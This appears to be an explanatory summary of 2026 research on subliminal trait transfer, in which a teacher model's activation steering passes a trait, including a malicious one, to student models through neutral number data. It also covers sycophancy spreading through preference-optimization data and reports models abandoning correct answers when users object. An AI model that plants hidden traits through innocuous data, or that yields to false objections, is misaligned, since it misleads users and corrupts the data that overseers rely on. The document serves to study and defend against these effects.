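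A change in a model can lie along a single direction and still involve thousands of activations that each change slightly, just as walking northeast changes both latitude and longitude. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) gave a teacher model a trait by adding one such direction to its activations at every token. Student models trained on the numbers it then generated shifted along the same direction, mainly in the layers where the researchers had altered the teacher.

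A constant push of this kind can still have visible effects at only a few positions. Suppose it raises the raw score of a particular number by 0.5 wherever that number could appear. If the number had a probability of 0.50, its probability rises to 0.62 and its log probability rises by 0.22. If it already had a probability of 0.99, its probability rises to 0.994 and its log probability rises by only 0.004. Most of the difference then falls at positions where the outcome was uncertain.

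Training can suppress a trait by acting on its internal direction, without marking any tokens. Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen student with a penalty that kept it from drifting along the direction for the malicious trait. Malicious answers fell from 29.5% to 6.4%, and the student learned the number task just as well.

The signal is also spread across the training examples. Within a single training step, an example's preference gap correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with how far the student moved towards the trait. When the researchers sorted the examples into ten groups and trained on each for 200 steps, the correlations were between 0.77 and 0.85. Averaging over a group removes some noise, but the result is also consistent with a small effect that accumulates over many examples.

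Sycophancy can spread through training data in a similar way. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% after direct preference optimization (DPO). In about half of the DPO data, a large Qwen model had written the preferred answers and a small one the rejected answers. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one on the same test. Training on that half alone gave a rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when the preferred and rejected answers were swapped.

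Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none of them showed the model giving in to a false objection. Blank and colleagues then tried to find the harmful examples with a method that had worked for other behaviours. Removing up to 60,000 of them only weakly affected the model's sycophancy.
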